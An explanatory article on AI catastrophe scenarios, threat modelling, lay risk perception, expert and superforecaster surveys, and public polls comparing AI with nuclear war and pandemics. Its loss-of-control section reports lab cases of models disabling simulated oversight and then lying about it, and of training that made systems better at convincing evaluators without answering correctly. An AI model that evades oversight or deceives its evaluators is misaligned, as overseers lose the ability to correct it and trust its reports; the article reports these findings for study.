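# AI catastrophe scenarios in public opinion and in expert threat models: nuclear escalation, terrorism and loss of control

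## Threat models, risk perception and framing

An AI catastrophe scenario is an account of how artificial intelligence could cause or contribute to harm on a vast scale. Three scenarios recur in public debate: AI contributing to a nuclear war, terrorists using AI to kill large numbers of people, and AI systems escaping human control. Specialists usually describe these dangers as chains of events and try to estimate how likely each step is. Most other people encounter them in headlines, poll questions, one-sentence warnings, novels and films. The two groups often disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, but they are also often answering different questions, and small changes in wording can change both groups' answers.

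Researchers set different thresholds for catastrophic risk, so a probability of catastrophe means little without a definition. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the term for widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Existential risk is narrower and covers only human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A war that killed ten million people would be a catastrophe, but far from an existential one.

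### What a threat model contains

A threat model is an explicit account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and how likely each step is. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, divide the wider practice of risk modelling into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a source of danger to the harm, and risk estimation, which assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps. They recommend doing both, because estimates made without scenarios miss pathways to harm, and decision-makers need estimates to weigh the risk against costs and benefits.

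Touzet and colleagues use "threat modelling" mainly for cases with an adversary who intends harm, such as a criminal gang or a terrorist organisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026), an assessment of the evidence on general-purpose AI, uses the term for any structured mapping of how an AI risk could materialise. Only the broader sense covers unintended nuclear war.

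A complete threat model has six parts: an actor, the capability that actor would need, the steps to the harm, the safeguards that might block those steps, the outcome, and a probability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), for example, builds each of its models from four quantities: the number of actors who would try a given kind of cyberattack, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that all the steps succeed, and the harm from one success. In the simplest version, expected harm per year is the product of the four.

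The third quantity is itself a product, so AI can change it a great deal. Suppose an attack needs five steps, and the attacker has a 50% chance at each one once the earlier steps have worked. The whole attack then succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If an AI system raises each chance to 60%, the attack succeeds almost 8% of the time, about two and a half times as often. By the same arithmetic, a safeguard that cuts the chance at a single step from 50% to 5% makes the whole attack ten times less likely to succeed, however good the attacker is at the other four.

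Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from access to AI. To measure it, modellers first estimate a baseline with little or no AI. In the method described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), specialists then judge how far evidence such as an AI model's benchmark score should shift each quantity in the risk model. Collecting probability judgements in this structured way is called expert elicitation. A computer then draws many random samples from the specialists' ranges and combines them into a distribution for the overall risk. Uplift may improve attackers' chance of success, but it may also let them launch more attacks or go after richer and better-defended targets.

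AI companies use threat models too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that starts from a set of catastrophic outcomes, works out scenarios that would lead to each, and then identifies the capabilities an attacker would need. But Touzet and colleagues complain that most published risk estimates go little further than measuring what a model can do. A capability score is an input to a threat model, but it doesn't show who would use the capability, against what target, or what would stop them. They also find that published estimates tend to neglect the dependence between steps. A group skilled enough to pass one obstacle is probably more likely to pass the next, so treating the two as independent gives the wrong overall estimate.

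### The three dangers in outline

In the nuclear scenario, the actors are the leaders and officers of nuclear-armed states. They could use AI in warning systems or in decision-support software, which advises people but doesn't decide for them. During a crisis, the software gives a false alarm or a bad recommendation, and the people in charge, with little time to check it, order a strike or a step that provokes one. The obvious safeguard is a person who can reject the advice, but automation bias weakens it. This is the tendency to over-rely on a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. The participants were annotating data, so the experiment is better evidence that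 automation bias exists than of how strong it would be in a command post.

In the terrorism threat model, the actor already wants to cause mass casualties but lacks the skill. The actor must plan an attack, obtain materials, make a weapon and use it. Safeguards include the refusals that developers train into their models, controls on dangerous materials, and police work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises Bengio and colleagues' position on biological and chemical weapons. They concluded that general-purpose AI can supply detailed information, including laboratory instructions and help when an experiment fails, but that how much this raises the real-world risk is very uncertain, because practical barriers to making an effective weapon remain. Most of the debate over this threat model concerns those barriers.

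Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems acting against their interests. The actor is usually the AI system itself, and the usual explanation is misalignment, in which the system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Misalignment can arise when developers train a model on an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no more likely to answer correctly.

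Loss of control would require AI systems to be capable of undermining human control, to have a propensity to do so, and to be deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. Researchers have seen parts of this behaviour in the laboratory, where some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet sustain the long autonomous operation such scenarios require. A judgement like this goes out of date quickly, since they also reported that the length of task AI agents could complete alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

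### How lay people judge risk

Few people judge how dangerous a technology is by multiplying probabilities. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues studied how people do judge danger. They asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to score 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, on nine scales. Three scales described the harm itself, covering whether it is immediate, whether it is usually fatal, and whether it kills people singly or in large numbers. The other six covered whether people choose the risk, whether they can control it, how new it is, how well science understands it, how well the people exposed understand it, and how much gut-level dread it arouses.

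Scores on the nine scales tended to move together in two groups. One, which the researchers called dread risk, covers consequences that are catastrophic, fatal and frightening. Later studies added lack of control and an unfair division of risks and benefits to this group. The other, unknown risk, covers dangers that are new, slow to show their effects and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of almost every scale.

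Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the exercise with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013. Participants who rated risk were told to consider only the chance of dying, give the least risky item a 10 and score the rest in proportion. Nuclear power averaged 64, behind only handguns at 77 and well above motor vehicles at 50, although cars kill and injure far more people every year. The sample was small, but its ranking of the 30 hazards was almost the same as in 1978, and dread had become more influential.

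In a larger replication, *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025) asked 382 people about 24 hazards, nine of them tied to newer concerns such as global warming and fake news. Dread and unfamiliarity appeared again in the average ratings, but individual ratings gave the pattern only modest support. So the two factors are better at explaining why a population fears one technology more than another than at predicting any one person's views. An AI takeover would presumably rate near the extreme on both, because it would be new, involuntary, uncontrollable and possibly fatal to everyone.

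The same participants showed a very strong inverse relation between perceived benefit and perceived risk. The more useful they thought something was, the safer they thought it was, even though useful things such as surgery can be dangerous. One explanation is that people judge both benefit and risk from their general feeling about the thing, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. Such feelings respond poorly to scale, and the weakening of emotion as the number of victims grows is called psychic numbing.

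People also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit called the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median answer was 13.4. Other students, asked about seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth place, gave a median of 4.7. The second number should have been at least as high, since every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in the sixth place, but words ending in "ing" are easier to think of. For the same reason, a disaster that people have watched in films may seem more likely than one they have never pictured.

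Slovic argued in *Perception of risk* (1987) that lay people sometimes lack information but have a richer idea of risk than experts do. Experts' ratings closely follow expected deaths. Lay people also consider whether the victims chose the danger, whether it could kill thousands at once, whether it threatens future generations and who gets the benefits. These are partly questions of value, which a death count leaves out. For example, two technologies might each kill an average of 100 people a year, one in separate accidents among willing users and the other in a single disaster each century that kills 10,000 bystanders. A person could fear the second more without misjudging the number of deaths. Slovic also thought an accident could matter as a signal, since a small mishap in a poorly understood system may be a warning of larger ones.

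The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) took the opposite view in *The Laws of Fear*, a review essay on Slovic's work. He concluded that people make many mistakes in thinking about risk and that sensible law will follow statistical evidence instead. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because people can reasonably care whether a danger is voluntary or fairly shared and still be badly wrong about how often it occurs. Sunstein's remedy is harder to apply to AI catastrophes, because there are no mortality statistics for AI takeovers and the experts' own figures rest heavily on judgement.

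### Framing, and what a message can change

Framing is the choice of which aspects of a risk to present and which words, comparisons and numbers to use. A writer can express the same estimate as "a 5% chance of extinction", "one chance in twenty" or "a 95% chance of avoiding extinction". If people's opinions depend on which version they read, those opinions are not very firm. Many frames also give readers something new to consider, such as a comparison with nuclear weapons or a famous scientist's signature, and readers who change their minds in response may have good reason to.

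*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* found that comparing nuclear strikes of different sizes can increase support for nuclear use. In the study, 2,957 American adults read a fictional news article about a ground war with Iran. Each participant chose between continuing the war and ending it sooner with a nuclear strike, which would kill 100,000 civilians in one version and 2 million in the other. Later, everyone saw both strikes alongside the ground war. People appalled by the smaller strike may come to accept it as a "lesser evil" next to the larger one.

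A message about risk can change four things. Judged probability is how likely a person thinks the event is. Worry is how much it troubles them. Salience is how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues, such as prices or health care. Willingness to act is how willing they are to do something about it, such as support a law, sign a petition, give money or change how they vote.

How likely people think a risk is, how much they worry about it and how much it affects their vote often differ. Someone can put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% and feel little worry. Someone else may think a biological attack very unlikely and still worry about it a great deal, because a vivid outcome can keep people from considering its probability, which Sunstein calls probability neglect. People can also believe the warnings, worry about them, and still choose a candidate based on food prices.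 A poll that finds widespread concern about AI therefore does not show that voters want politicians to put AI first. Good surveys measure these responses separately. For example, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) had academic AI experts and members of the public rate 71 short scenarios about AI's future, with separate ratings for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value.

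*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared the estimates of AI existential risk that 89 attendees gave before and after an event at Harvard University. The average estimate rose by 6 percentage points. Most attendees (54) gave the same estimate both times, while 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered theirs. Before the event, familiarity with the subject made no significant difference to the estimates, but afterwards people who had known less about it tended to give higher ones. The attendees had chosen to come to a talk on AI risk and gave their second answers on the spot, so the results do not establish a lasting effect on the wider public. The rise in estimated probability also does not measure how many attendees would now act on their concern, for example by writing to a politician.

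### The conjunction rule and the Poland experiment

Detail is one of the strongest tools of framing, and probability theory puts a limit on what it can legitimately do. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Under the conjunction rule, events A and B together can never be more probable than A alone, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens. Adding a detail to a prediction can therefore only lower its probability or leave it unchanged. The conjunction fallacy is the error of judging a detailed event more probable than the broader event that contains it.

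Tversky and Kahneman tested whether professionals obey the conjunction rule when forecasting world affairs. They surveyed 115 people at the Second International Congress on Forecasting, in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts from industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. Poland was then under martial law, and a Soviet invasion was easy to imagine. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations some time in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would completely suspend relations, both in 1983. Both groups used a nine-point scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

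The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Under the conjunction rule, the second figure should have been no higher than the first, but it was more than three times as high. Students at the University of British Columbia made a similar error when estimating the probability of natural disasters. They gave 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% for a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood.

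Tversky and Kahneman argue that a plausible cause changes the question people answer. People find it easier to estimate how likely a break in relations would be if the Soviet Union invaded Poland than to estimate how likely both events are together. The first probability is fairly high, and it raises their final estimate of the second.

One weakness of the Poland experiment as evidence of bad logic is that each forecaster saw only one of the two statements, so nobody directly ranked the combined event above one of its parts. Perhaps the first group failed to think of Poland, so their 0.14% was too low, and the longer statement reminded the second group of a real possibility. But the fallacy also appears when one person sees both options. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one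 and be over 55. The second cannot be more likely, but 58% chose it. When the question concerned one man's heart attack and a different man's age, the error rate fell to 29%, so the apparent link between age and heart attacks accounted for much of the error.

Some psychologists attribute part of this error to language, because in ordinary conversation a listener may take "he had a heart attack" to mean that he was not over 55. People also make the error much less often when the question asks how many people in a group fit each description, a result that Tversky and Kahneman themselves first reported.

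Under this rule, each step that an expert adds to an account of AI catastrophe can only lower the probability of that exact pathway, yet a reader may find the longer story easier to believe. The essay *Burdensome Details* applies the Poland result to futurists, whose detailed histories of the future can sound more plausible the more they assume. Tversky and Kahneman warned of an opposite error, in which judging by scenarios favours an outcome reached through one sequence of likely steps over an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways. A sceptic who shows that the eight steps in one story of AI takeover are jointly very improbable has shown only that this story is unlikely. The chance of a takeover by any route is at least as high as the chance of the most likely route, and may be a good deal higher.

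## What experts estimate, and how far they disagree

Expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe depend heavily on which experts researchers ask and what the researchers count as a catastrophe, though news reports often give a single percentage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates from 272 specialists in 37 countries on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of the 24, the specialists' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years was at least 10%, assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are.

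### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which specialists answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers in between. In September 2025 the experts gave their first ratings and could add written reasons. In October they saw the whole group's ratings and anonymous comments, and could change their own ratings. They did the same again in November, and 214 of the 272 experts finished all three rounds. Anonymity stops a famous professor's opinion from carrying extra weight, and repetition helps clear up disagreements caused only by different readings of a definition.

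To qualify, participants needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Most worked at universities or other research organisations, and only nine worked at companies that build the most advanced AI. Almost four in five came from North America or Europe.

The 24 risks come from a catalogue compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which sorts 1,725 risks from earlier lists. They include discrimination, fraud, job losses, weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Nuclear war set off by a faulty AI recommendation has no category of its own. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For weapons and cyberattacks, 84 people claimed expertise.

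For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert who put 10 points on "catastrophic" was giving a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. Experts did this once for a future with no new measures against AI risks, and once for a future in which governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

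| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers harm that people deliberately use AI to cause. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether they lead to harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit both, so adding the two percentages would count some of the same disasters twice.

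The chance that at least one of the 18 catastrophes happens is also unknown, because Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about it. The risks are probably not independent, since an AI race, for example, could make several of them worse at once. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If they overlapped completely, it would be no higher than the largest single estimate, 21.5%.

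The percentages are also means, which a minority with very high estimates can pull upward. For example, if four-fifths of a group said 5% and one-fifth said 85%, the mean would be 21%, though nobody gave that estimate. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

In a separate question, all 272 experts could pick up to three of the 24 risks as their top concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%), so almost three-quarters of the experts did not pick even the most common choice. The answers also differed from the severity ratings. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a top concern but twentieth in severity, perhaps because experts were now judging risks outside their own fields, or because they cared about things the severity scale didn't cover.

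### What counted as catastrophic

An outcome could reach the top level of the severity scale, "catastrophic", through any of ten kinds of harm. These included more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, a power failure across several countries, a total surveillance state and a worldwide collapse of democracy. A series of cyberattacks that cost more than $100 billion but killed nobody would therefore count as catastrophic, though a reader who sees only "a 21% chance of catastrophe from AI weapons and cyberattacks" will probably picture mass death.

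Some experts reached the top level of the scale on financial losses alone. One, commenting on weapons and cyberattacks, used a threshold of $20 billion a year ($100 billion over five years) and argued that attacks involving AI already cost far more than that. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic on the scale, even if society as a whole was flourishing.

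Losses of this size are plausible. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, published estimates of AI dangers in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The paper cites nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI in 2025. Five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion, although the FBI's figure includes crimes committed without AI.

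If every expert had counted losses this way, the average for weapons and cyberattacks would have been close to 100%. It was 21%, so most of them must have meant something else, such as a single huge attack or a large number of deaths. The figure combines answers to different questions, so it doesn't show how likely the experts thought a million deaths were.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equally serious. Treating a million deaths as equivalent to $100 billion in damage values each life at $100,000. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a trial run, because some of the risks already caused more damage than that every year. A single scale let them compare harms as different as bioweapons and privacy loss, but they could have asked for a separate probability of mass death for the few risks where it is plausible.

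Their strongest conclusion depends on this definition. They argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks, and they cite American dam safety guidelines. A 10% chance that a dam will kill a million people would clearly be intolerable. Whether a 10% chance of a large financial loss is intolerable depends on who loses the money and what they gain from the technology.

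The press made the estimates sound deadlier. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* begins with a one-in-five chance of dangerous AI capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". It mentions the $100 billion alternative only several paragraphs later. There it also calls a catastrophic outcome an "event", although some experts were adding up five years of ordinary losses.

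The headline is also wrong, because the article's five risks are the ones with the highest average severity across all five levels of harm. They include false information, with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, but not misalignment, with about 17%. Axios also reported that the chances stayed above 10% after mitigation, but the estimate for competitive dynamics fell to 7%.

### Two views of what AI is

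Averages hide how widely experts differ in their "P(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put his at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, has put his below 1%. Looking for the beliefs behind such differences, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, most of them academics, how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

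The answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control, expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself, and wanted to build very advanced AI later or never.

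Experts' views differed by occupation. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.6 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. On the statement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI system, safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9. Two journalists could therefore accurately report opposite views among "AI experts" if one asked safety researchers and the other asked engineers.

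Wording mattered here as well. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, since a risk can deserve attention and still be overstated. But a survey with only the first question would make experts look much more worried than a survey with only the second.

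Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. For example, 63% of participants had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew little more than the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. People who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated.

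However, the evidence for this explanation is weak. The correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity explained about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are worried about AI are more likely to read about AI safety. Field had participants read a short article, and their opinions barely changed, although most of the articles argued that advanced technology is dangerous. If ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, the arguments should probably have had more effect, although one short reading is a weak test.

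### Specialists and superforecasters in 2022

Experts can also be divided into specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists estimated the chances of various disasters, explained their reasoning and tried to change each other's minds.

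The tournament's thresholds were far higher than those of the Delphi study. A catastrophe had to kill at least 10% of the world's population within five years, or about 800 million people today. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports the overall results. In the table, the experts' figures for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in each field.

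| Median estimate, by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear war | 8% | 4% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The two groups were much closer on nuclear catastrophe than on AI catastrophe. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, so forecasters have a record of crises and near misses to start from. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was more likely to cause extinction. This makes sense if a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, while an AI system that had escaped human control might not.

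Later reports often drop the distinction between specialists and superforecasters. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an account of the Delphi study, gives the tournament's estimate of extinction from AI as "near 3 per cent". That was the specialists' median, about eight times the superforecasters' figure. The omission began with Saeri and colleagues, who attribute the 3% to "forecasters" in the tournament.

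*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in four months of discussion neither group materially changed the other's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Some participants blamed the format, in which they mostly exchanged written comments with strangers and often waited days for a reply. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the participants most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run questions, so they differed mainly about the longer term.

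The institute then brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

### Experts and the public

Experts are often more hopeful about AI than the public. The Pew Research Center's 2025 report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compared about 1,000 AI experts with more than 5,000 American adults. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 15% of the experts felt more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 51% of the public.

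A newer panel suggests the public may nevertheless consider a major AI disaster less likely than experts do. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely it was that an event caused by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

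Both findings can be true. A person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still think it will cause at least one disaster that kills 50 people within 25 years. The public may be worried about jobs, misinformation or the general direction of society without expecting a large disaster. The two surveys covered different people and different questions, so comparing them isn't conclusive, but it suggests that people who are more worried about AI don't always give higher probabilities of disaster.

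Estimates also depend heavily on how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe. When the institute asked its 2026 panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, the median expert gave a 1% chance by 2030 if AI progresses rapidly and 0.08% if it progresses slowly. For 2100, the estimates were 10% and 2%. The Delphi experts gave a higher estimate of 21% by 2030, but for a much lower threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion.

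### Can anyone check these numbers?

Many people distrust such estimates because nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* argues that no combined forecast of existential risk looks reliable, partly because there are no good data on long-range forecasters. Williams notes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that even superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-run questions, and that nobody knows whether their skill carries over to longer ones.

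The tournament's short-run questions allow a partial check of forecasters' accuracy. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, a good reason to prefer medians to the opinion of any one famous scientist.

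Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Across four measures, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. One of these outcomes was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%.

Forecasters who were more accurate in the short run gave neither higher nor lower estimates of long-run risk, so the results don't show that the specialists' higher estimates are more trustworthy. There is a stronger case that the 2022 estimates were too low. Experts in the 2026 panel thought a global AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely if progress is rapid. If the 2022 forecasters reasoned the same way, they would probably have given higher estimates had they known how fast AI would improve.

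Governments would still have to make judgements without estimates, because ignoring a danger that nobody can measure means treating it as small. The Delphi estimates will be easier to check than forecasts for 2100 because they run only until 2030. People may still disagree about how accurate they were, since at least one of the experts thought that cybercrime had already passed the financial threshold.

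Self-selection is a more serious problem for the Delphi study. People who already worry about AI are probably more willing to spend hours answering questions about it. Of the 826 people whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, only 20% completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. In the tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

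Saeri and colleagues accept that their experts may be more concerned than specialists in general. This self-selection could change the order of the 24 estimates as well as inflate them, because different people rated different risks, and those who study a danger may be especially worried about it. Only 34 people rated environmental harm, for example, so a few very worried raters could move its position considerably. The question about top concerns avoids this problem because every expert saw every risk. Weapons and power centralisation came near the top there too.

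Field tried to limit the problem by reporting safety researchers, academics and people in industry separately. Academics and industry staff also tended to agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so that result did not come from just a handful of safety specialists. The breakdown doesn't show how the 90% who didn't reply would have answered.

Superforecasters provide a better test, because they were chosen for their record of predictions. In 2022 they gave much lower estimates of AI catastrophe than the specialists did, so self-selection may explain part of that gap. But in 2026 they gave slightly higher estimates than the experts for a smaller AI disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Some people who do not study AI risk for a living therefore also believe that AI will probably cause a serious disaster by 2050. Estimates of the chance that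 AI will kill a tenth of humanity, or everyone, depend much more on whom the researchers ask.

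## How the public ranks AI against nuclear war and pandemics

Most Americans agree that preventing extinction from AI should be a priority alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war, but few pick AI when pollsters ask what is most likely to wipe out humanity. The comparison comes from a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

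The statement compares only priorities. Someone who thinks nuclear war is far more likely than AI to kill everyone could still sign it, perhaps because governments already work hard to prevent nuclear war. The headline of the press release went further and put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a news report from the same day, stayed closer to the text. It also quoted the preamble, in which CAIS explained that people find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that a short statement might open up discussion. To stay short, the statement gave an outcome but left out almost everything else a threat model contains, including the actor, the steps and the probability.

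### Who agreed, and why others did not

A few days later, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 American adults about the statement and adjusted the answers to match the population. It estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. When asked whether they supported or opposed it, 58% supported it and 22% opposed it.

Agreement is hard to interpret because the sentence combines three claims: that AI could cause extinction, that action is needed, and that this action should have the same priority as work on pandemics and nuclear war. A person who accepts only the first two could reasonably agree or disagree with the sentence.

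Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a follow-up survey of a new sample, in which 31% disagreed with the statement. Respondents explained their answers, and researchers sorted the explanations into themes. One explanation could fit several themes.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
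| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

About 11% of the whole sample disagreed with the statement because they thought other problems mattered more, and about 7% because they didn't believe AI would cause extinction. Many in the larger group objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and many brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Some of them might have agreed with a statement that only asked for action on AI.

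The comparison may also explain two survey results about age that seem to conflict. In April 2023 a YouGov poll found that 60% of American adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Yet Rethink Priorities found the most disagreement with the CAIS statement among people aged 18 to 24. Young people may worry about AI but still put other problems first. Among those who disagreed with the statement, 43% of the younger half mentioned other priorities, compared with 28% of the older half.

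Most people who answered "not yet" reasoned that because AI could not cause extinction in 2023, there was no need to act that year. That argument also assumes that there will be enough time to respond once AI becomes dangerous, but few of them said so. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so fewer people might give this answer today.

People don't always know why they hold an opinion, so some of these reasons may be rationalisations. Rethink Priorities' press release, *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*, also misreports one figure. It gives the share who said "not yet" as 7.9%, but the full report gives that share as 21.6%, and 7.9% as the share who said both "not yet" and "other priorities".

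### Which dangers people put first

In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 American adults to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 55%, and "robots / artificial intelligence" came fifth with 16%. The margin of error was almost four percentage points, so AI was effectively tied with volcanoes and tsunamis (15%) and perhaps with the death of the bees (11%).

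Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, gave 1,452 British adults three blank spaces and asked what would be most likely to cause extinction in the next 100 years. They compared the answers with those from an earlier British YouGov poll that had given respondents a list.

| Cause of extinction | US, August 2025, list | Britain, 2023, list | Britain, 2024, no list |
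|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 55% | 42% (with other weapons of mass destruction) |
| Climate change | 34% | 38% | 58% |
| Pandemic | 26% | 29% | 37% |
| Asteroid or other cosmic event | 22% | 20% | 25% |
| AI | 16% | 17% | 9% |

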